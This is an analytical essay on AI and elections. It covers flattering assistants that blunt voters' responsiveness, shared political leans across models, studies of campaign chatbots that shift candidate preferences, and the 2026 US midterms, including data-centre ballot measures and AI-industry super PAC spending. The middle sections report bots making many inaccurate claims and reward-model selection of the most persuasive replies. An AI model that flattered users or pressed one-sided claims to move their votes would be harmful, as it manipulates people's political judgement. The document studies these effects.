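In the toy model, flattery mostly lowers responsiveness. Suppose a mayor lets the roads deteriorate, and accurate news would lower every resident's rating of her by two points out of ten. If half the residents admire her and an assistant reassures them, so that their ratings don't change, the average falls by only one point. Voters' responsiveness has halved, even though the assistant hasn't raised anyone's opinion of the mayor.

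Luettgau and colleagues tested flattery in a second study with 1,711 participants. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to support what the user already believed, and another to argue for a side chosen at random. People who used these versions and people who used the ordinary one changed their beliefs in true and false statements by similar amounts, with a difference of 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.12).

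This is good evidence that a short conversation with a flattering assistant doesn't spread many false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the researchers didn't ask participants how sure they were. They did ask about political opinions, but if flattery had pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, the shifts would have cancelled out in the average. Their measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the middle of the scale, so it would not have counted someone whose agreement rose from 5 to 7.

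Potter and colleagues faced a similar problem. Many Biden supporters said the conversation had strengthened their views, and 42 of them said the model agreed with them most of the time. But their scores could hardly rise, because many had already given Biden all 100 points.

Taylor and Richey found that people who had used ChatGPT were confident about what they had learned, but no more so than people who had used Google. Ordinary chatbots may therefore create no more false confidence than search does, though the experiments covered only two topics and didn't test a model that flattered its users.

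Knowledge and confidence needn't rise together. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured both after conversations with a chatbot, and concluded that users' engagement and sense of their own political competence mattered more than the quality of the chatbot's explanations. So the same answer might teach one person something but only make another more confident.

Studies that ask people whether they have learned something can't show whether AI use helped or harmed their judgement. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a prototype voting advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who used chatbots every day had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely used them. The daily users may have asked better questions or simply liked the tool more.

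A better test would add a second stage after some participants had used a flattering assistant and others a neutral one. Researchers would then show everyone the same new fact about the government, such as an auditor's finding that hospital waits had grown. If the group that used the flattering assistant changed its rating of the government less, flattery would have made that group less responsive to new facts, even if both groups had scored the same on a quiz about the facts.

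### When many voters get similar answers

A slanted answer to one voter matters little in a large electorate unless other voters get the same slant. Most of the evidence that this might happen comes from tests of the models themselves. Potter and colleagues ran a simulated vote in which 16 of 18 models chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him in most rounds.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared a larger, newer set of 41 models with 60,000 American survey respondents on 46 policy questions. All 41 fell on the Democratic side overall, but they differed more on single issues. Of eight models the researchers examined closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate, so voters who used different assistants would get different slants on some questions.

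Part of the similarity seems to come from the way developers turn a raw model into a chatbot. Aldahoul and colleagues tested the Falcon, Llama and Qwen model families before and after this stage. The raw versions were mostly close to the political centre, but all three chatbot versions were further left, near the position of strong Democrats. Voters who switch between companies' chatbots may therefore get less variety than they expect.

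Answers to survey questions can exaggerate the slant users see. The team also took 1,019 political conversations that people had had with older versions of ChatGPT and put the same questions to five newer models. Three AI judges classified the answers to 883 of them. Depending on the model, 64% to 80% of the answers were neutral. Every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. As a share of all answers, the gap was 7 percentage points for Grok and 24 for Mistral. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed.

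A political lean shared by AI models biases users in the same direction to the extent that they absorb it. The experiment with newer models found no sign that users absorb it in a short conversation. So far, the evidence that models lean the same way is stronger than the evidence that this changes votes.

Facts that several assistants all leave out could matter more than opinions they share, because a user may disagree with a liberal answer about taxes but can't consider a fact she never sees. Auditors have found several models giving the same outdated answer about voting rules, but none of the experiments here tested whether people who used different assistants all missed the same fact about a government. Such an omission would add shared bias and, like the refusals, could lower responsiveness.

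### How voters can learn more and still judge worse

Voters could do well on knowledge tests even if elections have weakened as a channel of human influence, because an electorate can know more on average and still fail to notice something important.

Suppose a city has 100,000 voters, and its mayor's record has five parts: roads, crime, waiting times, taxes and the pension fund. Without AI, each voter knows about one part, and 20,000 voters know about each. With AI, every voter knows about the first four parts and nobody knows about the pension fund. The average score on a quiz covering all five rises from 20% to 80%.

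Now suppose the mayor takes money from the pension fund to repair the roads. Before AI, 20,000 voters would have noticed the worsening fund and 20,000 would have noticed the better roads. With AI, all the voters notice the better roads, but none notice that the money came from the fund. The voters are better informed than before, but the mayor has more reason to neglect the fund.

These voters would judge most of the mayor's record more accurately than they used to. Whether the election corrects her better or worse overall depends on how much the missing part matters. A knowledge test would reveal the problem only if it included a question about the pension fund, and the researcher writing it may rely on the same well-known sources as the assistant. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from think-tank reports on four prominent national issues, on which assistants have plenty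 of material.

In the German study, Gemini's advice could have left many voters better off individually while still skewing the overall result. It would have matched just over half of voters with a party closer to their views on the three issues measured than their original choice. But if everyone had followed the advice, the AfD would have received ten percentage points more of the vote than under the expert match.

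### The missing experiment

No study described here varied both what a government had done and whether voters used AI. Taylor and Richey came closest with their question about crime rates. Their participants could learn the correct figure, but because the rate was the same for everyone, the experiment couldn't show whether people with ChatGPT would have judged a government differently if crime had been higher.

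The table uses invented numbers to show why both have to vary. It gives the share of voters who support the mayor in well-run and badly run cities, assuming there are equal numbers of each.

| What voters use | Well-run cities | Badly run cities | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their usual sources | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| AI that blunts judgement | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 points |
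| AI that favours every mayor | 65% | 45% | 55% | 20 points |
| AI that sharpens judgement | 65% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |

A study that measured only average support would detect a change only in the third row. It would miss both the assistant that halved voters' responsiveness and the one that raised it by half.

Researchers could estimate the two effects together with the equation

support = a + gθ + (Δb × A) + (Δg × A × θ)

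θ is the city's real performance, with the average city at 0, and A is 1 for voters with AI and 0 for everyone else. The constant a is support for the mayor of an average city among voters without AI, and g is how strongly those voters respond to performance. Δb is how much AI changes support in an average city, and Δg is how much it changes that response. If well-run cities have θ = 1 and badly run ones have θ = −1, the blunting assistant in the table has Δb = 0 and Δg = −5.

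A laboratory version could tell participants about invented towns with good or bad records, through either an assistant or news reports based on the same documents. This would be cheap, and the researchers would know exactly how the towns differed. But participants would have no direct experience of the towns, such as driving on their roads, and the assistant would have complete information, which real assistants often lack.

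A field version would follow voters in many cities through most of a mayor's term and use engineers' scores for the roads to measure the mayor's performance. The researchers would give randomly chosen voters access to an AI assistant and leave the rest with their usual sources. They would then ask everyone how well their mayor had done, how sure they were, and how they planned to vote.

Random assignment would make the people with and without AI comparable, but not the cities. Well-run cities might also have better newspapers, which would give an assistant better material. The researchers could reduce this problem by measuring changes within each city, for example whether AI users noticed sooner than others when the roads deteriorated. Brazil's audits are a stronger model because a lottery decided which voters learned about corruption before they voted.

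Such an experiment could also separate shared errors from individual ones. If the average rating from a large group of AI users differed from the engineers' score, but the average from other voters didn't, the assistant would probably have led many of its users to make the same error.

But if only a few people in each city used the assistant, officials would have no reason to change what they did. To test whether officials respond when voters use it, researchers would have to offer the assistant to most voters in some cities and not in others, then compare how the mayors spent their cities' money.

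## Measuring AI persuasion and targeting by campaigns

Campaigns can tell an AI model to help them change votes. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models changed people's opinions only when the researchers told them to argue for a side. Two larger studies from December 2025 measured how persuasive such arguments are and what makes some models more persuasive than others.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

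Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging a few messages with the bot. The researchers told the bots to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Participants knew that the bot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

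The table shows how far apart the two groups in each country ended up. In Canada and Poland, some people talked to a version of the bot that was told to avoid facts and evidence. The last column shows how many more people in every hundred said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's bot than after talking to the rival's.

| Country | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap when bots avoided facts | Difference in stated votes |
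|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures compare people who heard opposite cases. A campaign would want to compare its bot with no bot, and that effect is smaller. If both bots in a country worked equally well, each would account for half the gap, or about five points in Canada and one and a half in the United States.

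The American average also combines different effects on opponents and supporters. The Doctor Will See You Now reported that people who had favoured Trump moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to her bot, while Harris supporters moved 1.5 points towards Trump after talking to his. People who already liked a candidate had little room to like them more, but Lin and colleagues found that they rated their chance of voting about two points higher after talking to their own side's bot than after talking to the other side's. The Canadian experiment found no clear effect of this kind.

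*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The chatbots had a larger effect in all three countries, although, unlike adverts, they require voters to reply.

The largest effects came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to a bot arguing for the measure were afterwards about 15 points more favourable to it than a control group, and strong supporters who heard the case against it were about 6 points less favourable. Among the 193 people without strong views, those who heard the case for it were 23 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. This may be because few people had thought much about psychedelics, whereas almost every American had an opinion of Donald Trump. If that explains the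 larger effects, campaign bots would have the most influence in local races and referendums, where voters also have the fewest other sources of information.

### How much of the effect lasted

The team contacted the American participants again more than a month later. Reports of the study often say that a third of the effect remained. That figure compares how much each person's rating changed during the conversation with how much of that change remained at the follow-up. On this measure 34% remained, or 25% on the cautious assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

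In a simpler comparison of the two groups at the follow-up, the gap in preference was 26% of its original size, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues explain that a smaller effect in a smaller sample is hard to detect, and they ran simulations to show that their measure detects lasting effects more often. But that measure gives up the main advantage of a randomised experiment, because someone whose rating rose for reasons unrelated to the bot, and stayed up, also counts as evidence that persuasion lasts.

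People who had talked to the Harris bot were still about three points more likely to say they would vote for her (uncertainty range 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no lasting difference in stated votes for Trump. A third is therefore a reasonable but rough working figure.

### What the facts did, and how accurate they were

Without facts and evidence, the bots lost 59% of their effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. An early version of the study covered only the United States and Massachusetts, and a referee objected that noting which strategies the bots used couldn't show which ones worked (peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*). The Canadian and Polish experiments addressed this objection by varying the strategy at random.

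Many of the bots' factual claims were wrong. In all three countries, bots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than bots arguing for the other candidate. In the United States, the researchers' estimates imply that the Harris bot's first message scored about 88 out of 100 for accuracy and the Trump bot's about 53. The Trump bot became more accurate as the conversation went on, and the gap shrank to about nine points by the last message. Twelve other models showed the same imbalance when the researchers asked them to write an opening message.

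An AI model scored the messages for accuracy. Its ratings of a separate set of news articles had a correlation of 0.79 with those of professional fact-checkers, and a panel of Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed with its verdicts on the bots. But its published explanations show that it also marked statements down for reasons other than falsehood. It gave 0 to a message praising Harris's openness because the message was subjective and one-sided. It gave 25 to a message crediting Trump with economic growth, partly because the message left out that the growth had begun under Obama. The accuracy gap therefore reflects both false statements and problems of omission and framing, and a fact-checker who read one sentence at a time would not mark down the latter.

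One referee thought the results could reassure people. The bots were polite and fairly accurate, and the referee pointed out that cable news, social media and opinionated relatives also have faults. The comparison is fair if people would otherwise learn about candidates from those sources, and if campaigns keep telling their bots to be respectful and factual.

### What makes a model more persuasive

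Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, looked for techniques that a campaign could use to make AI more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the researchers could measure a model's total effect as well as the difference between models.

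The models moved people by about 9 points on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models did slightly better. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. What developers did with a model after its initial training, and the instructions it received, could make a larger difference. The table shows four such changes and how each affected the share of accurate claims.

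| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | up 2.3 points | down 16 points (newer GPT-4o) |
| Sending only the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | no clear change | up 4.9 points |

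The second change added a scoring model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a campaign with little money could use the method without an AI company's permission.

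Facts again did most of the work. Instructions to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than instructions to give information, and some did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim went with a gain of 0.3 points. (Models may be unusually bad at the other methods, for example because people doubt that a machine means what it says.)

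Combining the most effective techniques shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In these conversations, the bots averaged 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the bots did not persuade people by misleading them. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims a bot made. The errors look like a by-product of asking a model for many facts quickly.

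The accurate statements matter more for the claim about elections. In the most persuasive conversations, people heard about 16 accurate statements, more than three times as many as in an average conversation, and a model had chosen all of them to support one side. They also heard about seven inaccurate statements, which a perfect fact-checker would have removed. It is unknown how much persuasion would remain, but these results suggest that most of it could. A campaign bot could therefore shift votes substantially using only accurate statements, which is the test that separates a weakened electoral channel from disinformation.

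Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model's ability to produce facts instantly might make it more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Their June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations are important because a referee had complained that the earlier election experiments measured only what people said. But giving to a cause is easier than voting against one's own party, and a donor doesn't have to remember the argument until polling day.

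### Tailoring messages to individual voters

People who worry about AI campaigning often worry about microtargeting, which means using data about a person to choose the message most likely to persuade them. Many came to believe that microtargeting works extremely well after Cambridge Analytica's claims about the 2016 Brexit referendum and American election. It can work only if people differ in what persuades them, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this assumption. AI also removes most of the labour of profiling people and writing to each of them, which the paper notes used to limit microtargeting.

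Personalisation made the AI only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, ranging from telling the model what the participant thought about the issue to training it on nine facts about each person, such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. In the Polish election experiment, bots that didn't personalise their arguments were not clearly less persuasive, although the margin of error was several points wide.

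*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that targeted messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Interactive messages were not clearly better either, which contradicts the British finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversation helps. The British finding is probably more reliable because it came from a far larger sample.

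Targeting may still be useful for deciding whom to contact, rather than what to say to them. If a bot moves opponents and undecided voters but hardly changes what supporters think, a list of undecided voters would help a campaign more than a better script. Lin and colleagues also had the bots in Canada and Poland discuss the issue that each participant had named as most important, so even the least personalised conversations there may have involved some targeting.

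### An illustration: from four points to 0.13

Suppose that a bot moves each person it talks to by 4 points towards a candidate, that it reaches 10% of voters, and that a third of the effect lasts until election day. Across the whole electorate, the average preference moves by

4 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13 points.

The 0.13 is a movement on the 0 to 100 scale, not a share of the vote. A voter who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the same candidate, while one who moves from 49 to 53 may vote differently. A shift of 0.13 could therefore change no votes, or more than 0.13% of them, depending on how many of the people reached were undecided. The referees also raised this point, and one doubted that it means much when a committed supporter falls from 100 to 98.

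How people say they will vote is closer to what decides an election. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that roughly one in 25 Americans and one in 10 Canadians and Poles reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. But some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, and the candidate experiments had no group without a chatbot that could be used to measure how many do.

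Two of the three numbers in the illustration are on the high side. The 4 points come from Trump supporters who talked to the Harris bot, and the average voter would move less. The 10% reach is higher than Pew's 8% for election use of any chatbot, whether or not a campaign runs it. The third number may be too low. If the conversations take place in the last few days of the campaign, little of the effect has time to fade, and the average movement could be as high as 0.4 points.

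### Getting voters to talk to a campaign

Most participants in these experiments were paid to take a survey. In Britain they could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, so many people must have found it interesting. But they had already agreed to answer questions. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary attention a critical bottleneck, and cite early work suggesting that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people to have outside a survey.

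People who choose to open a campaign's chatbot will also differ from people assigned to one in a study. Many will already support the candidate. Going by the American results, the chatbot would mainly raise turnout among those supporters and convert few opponents. The opponents who did try it might be unusually open to persuasion, or might only want to argue.

Voters may also distrust a bot that they know to be partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics over three rounds of conversation when they thought it was politically biased. A campaign's bot is openly biased, so the full reduction should apply to it. The reduction evidently isn't large enough to cancel the effect, because participants in the election experiments knew the bot was trying to persuade them and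 were still persuaded. In Canada, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

Campaigns can send voters AI-written text messages or emails, which take less attention than a conversation because voters don't have to reply. In the British experiments, such messages had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. But the participants were taking a survey and had a reason to read to the end, whereas people delete most campaign messages after a glance.

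Outsiders can't judge how much AI persuasion took place in the 2026 campaign without records that only campaigns and their suppliers hold. The useful records show how many people replied to the bot, how many stayed for more than two exchanges, how many of those were not already supporters, and what the bot told them. The number of messages sent is a poor measure of persuasion. A campaign could also measure the bot's effect on turnout cheaply by withholding it from a randomly chosen tenth of its list and using public voting records to compare turnout between the two groups.

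### The case against alarm

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people have exaggerated the danger of generative AI to elections. Mass persuasion is hard for anyone, because voters have loyalties, habits and other sources of information, and many pay little attention to politics. AI makes campaign material cheaper to produce but doesn't give people more time to read it. In 2023, they and the psychologist Hugo Mercier had already argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown.

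The later experiments support part of this. Tailored messages were barely more persuasive than generic ones, as sceptics of microtargeting expected, and a four-point effect in a survey shrinks to a fraction of a point in an election. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both December studies, calls AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

One good reply is that much of the older evidence for small effects comes from adverts and leaflets, which can't answer a question or respond to an objection. A model can do both, and it persuaded people more than a written message did. Campaigns still have to get voters' attention, but the attention they do get has more effect.

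The other is that persuasion may reach people through assistants they already use. Vargiu and Nai expect voters to encounter political arguments more often as AI becomes part of chat platforms, virtual assistants and social media feeds, and they ask who will control this capacity to persuade. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have to attract anyone to a campaign website, and its users may not expect it to take sides. So far, evidence on ordinary assistants suggests small or undetectable effects, but nobody was trying to make those assistants persuasive. The companies that own them have their own political interests, and some spend money on elections.

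Simon and Altay seem to be right for now about what campaigns can do with their own bots. Their "yet" depends on reach, which can change faster than people's resistance to persuasion. Their argument is mostly about whether AI will change who wins, but persuasion could leave every winner unchanged and still make votes reflect less accurately what governments have done.

### When rival campaigns cancel out

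If both parties use bots, much of the effect on the result should cancel out, because the result depends on the difference between the two parties' gains. Each party's gain is its reach multiplied by the effect of a conversation and by the share of that effect that lasts. The table extends the illustration to a contest between party A and party B, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | A's gain | B's gain | Net effect |
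|---|---|---|---|
| Both reach 10% of voters a month before the election | 0.13 | 0.13 | none |
| A can afford to reach 30% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 towards A |
| B talks to its 10% in the last few days | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 towards B |
| Only A has a working bot | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 towards A |

The most obvious reason opposing campaigns' effects might not cancel out is that one side has more money. Even with cheap bot software, campaigns must pay to find voters and get them to start a conversation. Timing also matters if two thirds of the effect fades within a month. A party with money left in the final week can undo a poorer rival's earlier gains when the rival can no longer respond.

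Unequal access to good models could have the same result. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful groups with privileged access to the best training methods could gain a substantial advantage, but their result for the small Llama model suggests that rivals might catch up cheaply. A greater risk may be that a company allows one party to use its models for campaigning and refuses another, or applies the same rule to both but enforces it unevenly.

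Inaccuracy doesn't seem to make a bot less persuasive. In Canada, the bot supporting the Conservative leader made more inaccurate claims than the rival bot, yet its effect on how people said they would vote was at least as large. Even if the effects of opposing bots on the vote total cancel out, the two groups of voters pick up different errors.

In the toy model, an advantage for one side adds shared bias (b). If governments usually raise more money than their challengers, that bias favours whoever is in office, and Bagg's defence of elections can't accommodate bias of that kind.

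### Why equal campaigns can still weaken voters' judgement

Two equally strong campaigns can cancel out each other's effect on the vote count and still make the result depend less on the government's record. A small example shows how this can happen when neither campaign makes a false statement.

Suppose a mayor's record has ten parts. A good mayor has succeeded in seven of them and a bad mayor in three. Each voter notices one part at random and supports the mayor if it went well. The good mayor then gets 70% of the vote and the bad one 30%, a difference of 40 points.

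Now suppose both parties have a bot, and each bot talks to half of the voters. The mayor's bot describes one of her successes, and the challenger's describes one of the mayor's failures. Good and bad mayors both have at least one success and one failure, so both get 50%. Average support across good and bad mayors is 50% with or without the bots, but the bots reduce the gap between a good mayor's support and a bad one's from 40 points to zero. If the bots reach only 10% of voters, the gap falls to 36 points.

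Campaigns picked favorable facts long before AI, but a bot's conversations with voters are private, so an opponent can't answer its claims as she could in a televised debate. In both December studies, participants heard only one side of the argument in each conversation.

Tailoring adds to this even if it persuades hardly anyone. A bot that talks to drivers about roads, parents about schools and pensioners about the pension fund may gain less than half a point by doing so, according to the British estimate. But each group then judges the mayor on a different part of her record, which makes the electorate more like the self-interested voters in Ferejohn's model, whom officials can play off against each other. A campaign has a reason to encourage this whenever its candidate looks better to particular groups than to the public as a whole. Researchers have measured the effect of tailoring on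 persuasion, but that doesn't show how large this harm might be.

In the example, a bot needs only one fact. Real bots persuade by giving many, which should help good mayors. The bot of a mayor with seven successes has more to say than the bot of a mayor with three, though neither has enough true successes to fill 22 claims. A bot for a mayor with a poor record would have to repeat itself, turn to smaller matters or make things up. If voters notice, campaign bots might even make them more responsive (g) to the record, especially voters who would otherwise have known nothing about it or who talk to both sides' bots.

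Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by adding a bot for each party to the laboratory experiment with invented towns. Some participants would talk to one bot in private, others would watch the two bots argue, and a third group would read an ordinary news report. If the good mayor beat the bad one by 20 points among those who watched the argument, but by only 5 among those who talked to a single bot, the damage would come from the privacy of the conversations. Requiring campaigns to publish what their bots say would then be a more promising remedy than fact-checking them.

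## Checking whether voters can notice and reverse a loss of human influence

Voters can correct a government only if they notice what has gone wrong and can blame someone for it. A slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state is hard to notice and hard to blame on anyone, even for voters with good information. In the US midterms of November 2026, voters acted on AI mainly where they could see it, by voting against data centres.

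### Why the drift is hard to vote on

Inflation is about the easiest problem for voters to act on. *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about nine in ten of the roughly 100,000 midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, which shoppers could notice and anyone could look up. President Trump blamed his predecessor, but about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had fuelled inflation, and his party lost the House and the Senate.

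A loss of human influence would probably come more slowly. In the toy model with g at 1, if a government that exactly half the voters would otherwise remove allows a drift of 0.4, 65.5% vote against it. If the same drift is spread evenly over eight terms, and voters judge each government only on what changed while it held office, each government adds 0.05 and 52.0% vote against it. A shared bias of just 0.1 towards whoever is in office cuts that to 48.0%, so all eight governments survive. With the same bias, a single government that allowed the whole drift would still lose, with 61.8% against it.

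There is also no agreed way to measure the gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers lack an outside reference point for judging how well many societal systems serve people. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, since people can't easily control laws they don't understand. These measures are harder to interpret than an inflation rate, because laws can grow complicated without AI, and a company that lets software choose its delivery routes may not have lost any control that matters to people.

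People could also get richer while they lose influence. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If national income tripled while their share fell to 25%, total wages would still rise by a quarter, and a voter who looked only at her pay would have no complaint. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that visible prosperity could hide it. The United States in 2026 doesn't test this clearly, because voters were angry about prices even though the AI building boom was the main driver of growth and stocks had risen more than 10% since January.

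Voters may also not know whom to remove. If a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with software, responsibility could be split among the agency that chose the software, the legislature that cut the budget, and the company that set the system's defaults. Competition between countries makes the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a country that holds back from AI will risk falling behind those that don't. Voters who judge by growth might then punish the government that tried to keep people in charge.

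In the midterms, many people voted on an issue that is also abstract and hard to measure, which counts against the argument so far. About three in ten voters named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But they could blame Trump, who had laid off thousands of federal workers and imposed tariffs without asking Congress. Voters may be able to act on a loss of influence when they can see somebody taking it from them.

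### AI on the ballot in 2026

By late 2026, most American voters disliked AI. In the AP poll, about six in ten said it would do more to hurt society than to help it. Two-thirds said so in an NBC exit poll, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it, and 32% wanted them to continue (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

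Far fewer people based their vote on AI. Only about a quarter of voters in the AP poll called it a crucial factor, and they could call several factors crucial. When AP asked for the single most important issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

Data centres mattered more. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports that voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

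A data centre has a known location and needs an official's approval, so it has little in common with the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In August 2026 the same researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65% opposed having one in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, respondents gave mostly local reasons: 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Many of these people would probably have objected to a chemical plant for the same reasons.

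Their motives may not matter much, because blocking data centres would slow the growth of AI, provided companies can't build them elsewhere. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, which suggests he thinks they can.

The ballot measures also let people vote on one issue separately from all the others, which they couldn't do when choosing a candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway.

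It is hard to say how many seats opposition to data centres decided. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race, compared with 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats had campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have come to oppose them because their party did.

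Texas is a better example of the loop, because the governor anticipated the voters' judgement and acted before the election. Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters what the group had found, called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. She won, although Democrats did so well nationally that she might have won without the issue. The loop depended on outsiders checking the permits to see whether Abbott had done what he said.

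### Laws and promises

The case that ordinary politics can handle AI rests on legislation as well as elections. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California passed a law that September requiring the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law in December. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House in 2026.

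In January 2026, Microsoft also promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns to lower its property taxes. It was responding to the kind of local complaint that voters later took to the ballot.

Most of these measures address problems other than the drift. The California and New York laws are mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse, and a company could comply with both while selling software that replaces every caseworker in the state. Colorado's law came closer because, as passed in 2024, it let people appeal some automated decisions, to a human where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it in 2025, before it had taken effect. So politicians have shown that they can regulate AI quickly when the harm is easy to describe, but they easily delayed the one rule that would have kept a human official available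 to people.

### Money from both sides of the AI industry

Two networks with ties to AI companies spent heavily on the midterms. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates.

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), but a donation with that condition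 can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

NDTV Profit reports that the industry-friendly network Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it, which helps explain why 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. About 74% of their spending on federal candidates went to primaries, according to UA.News.

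The evidence from the races where the money might have mattered is mixed. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit, UA.News and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and counts each network's affiliates as part of the network.

| Candidate | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House primary, New York | about $8 million against | about $15 million for | Lost, 35% to 39% |
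| Valerie Foushee, House primary, North Carolina | – | more than $1.6 million for | Won narrowly |
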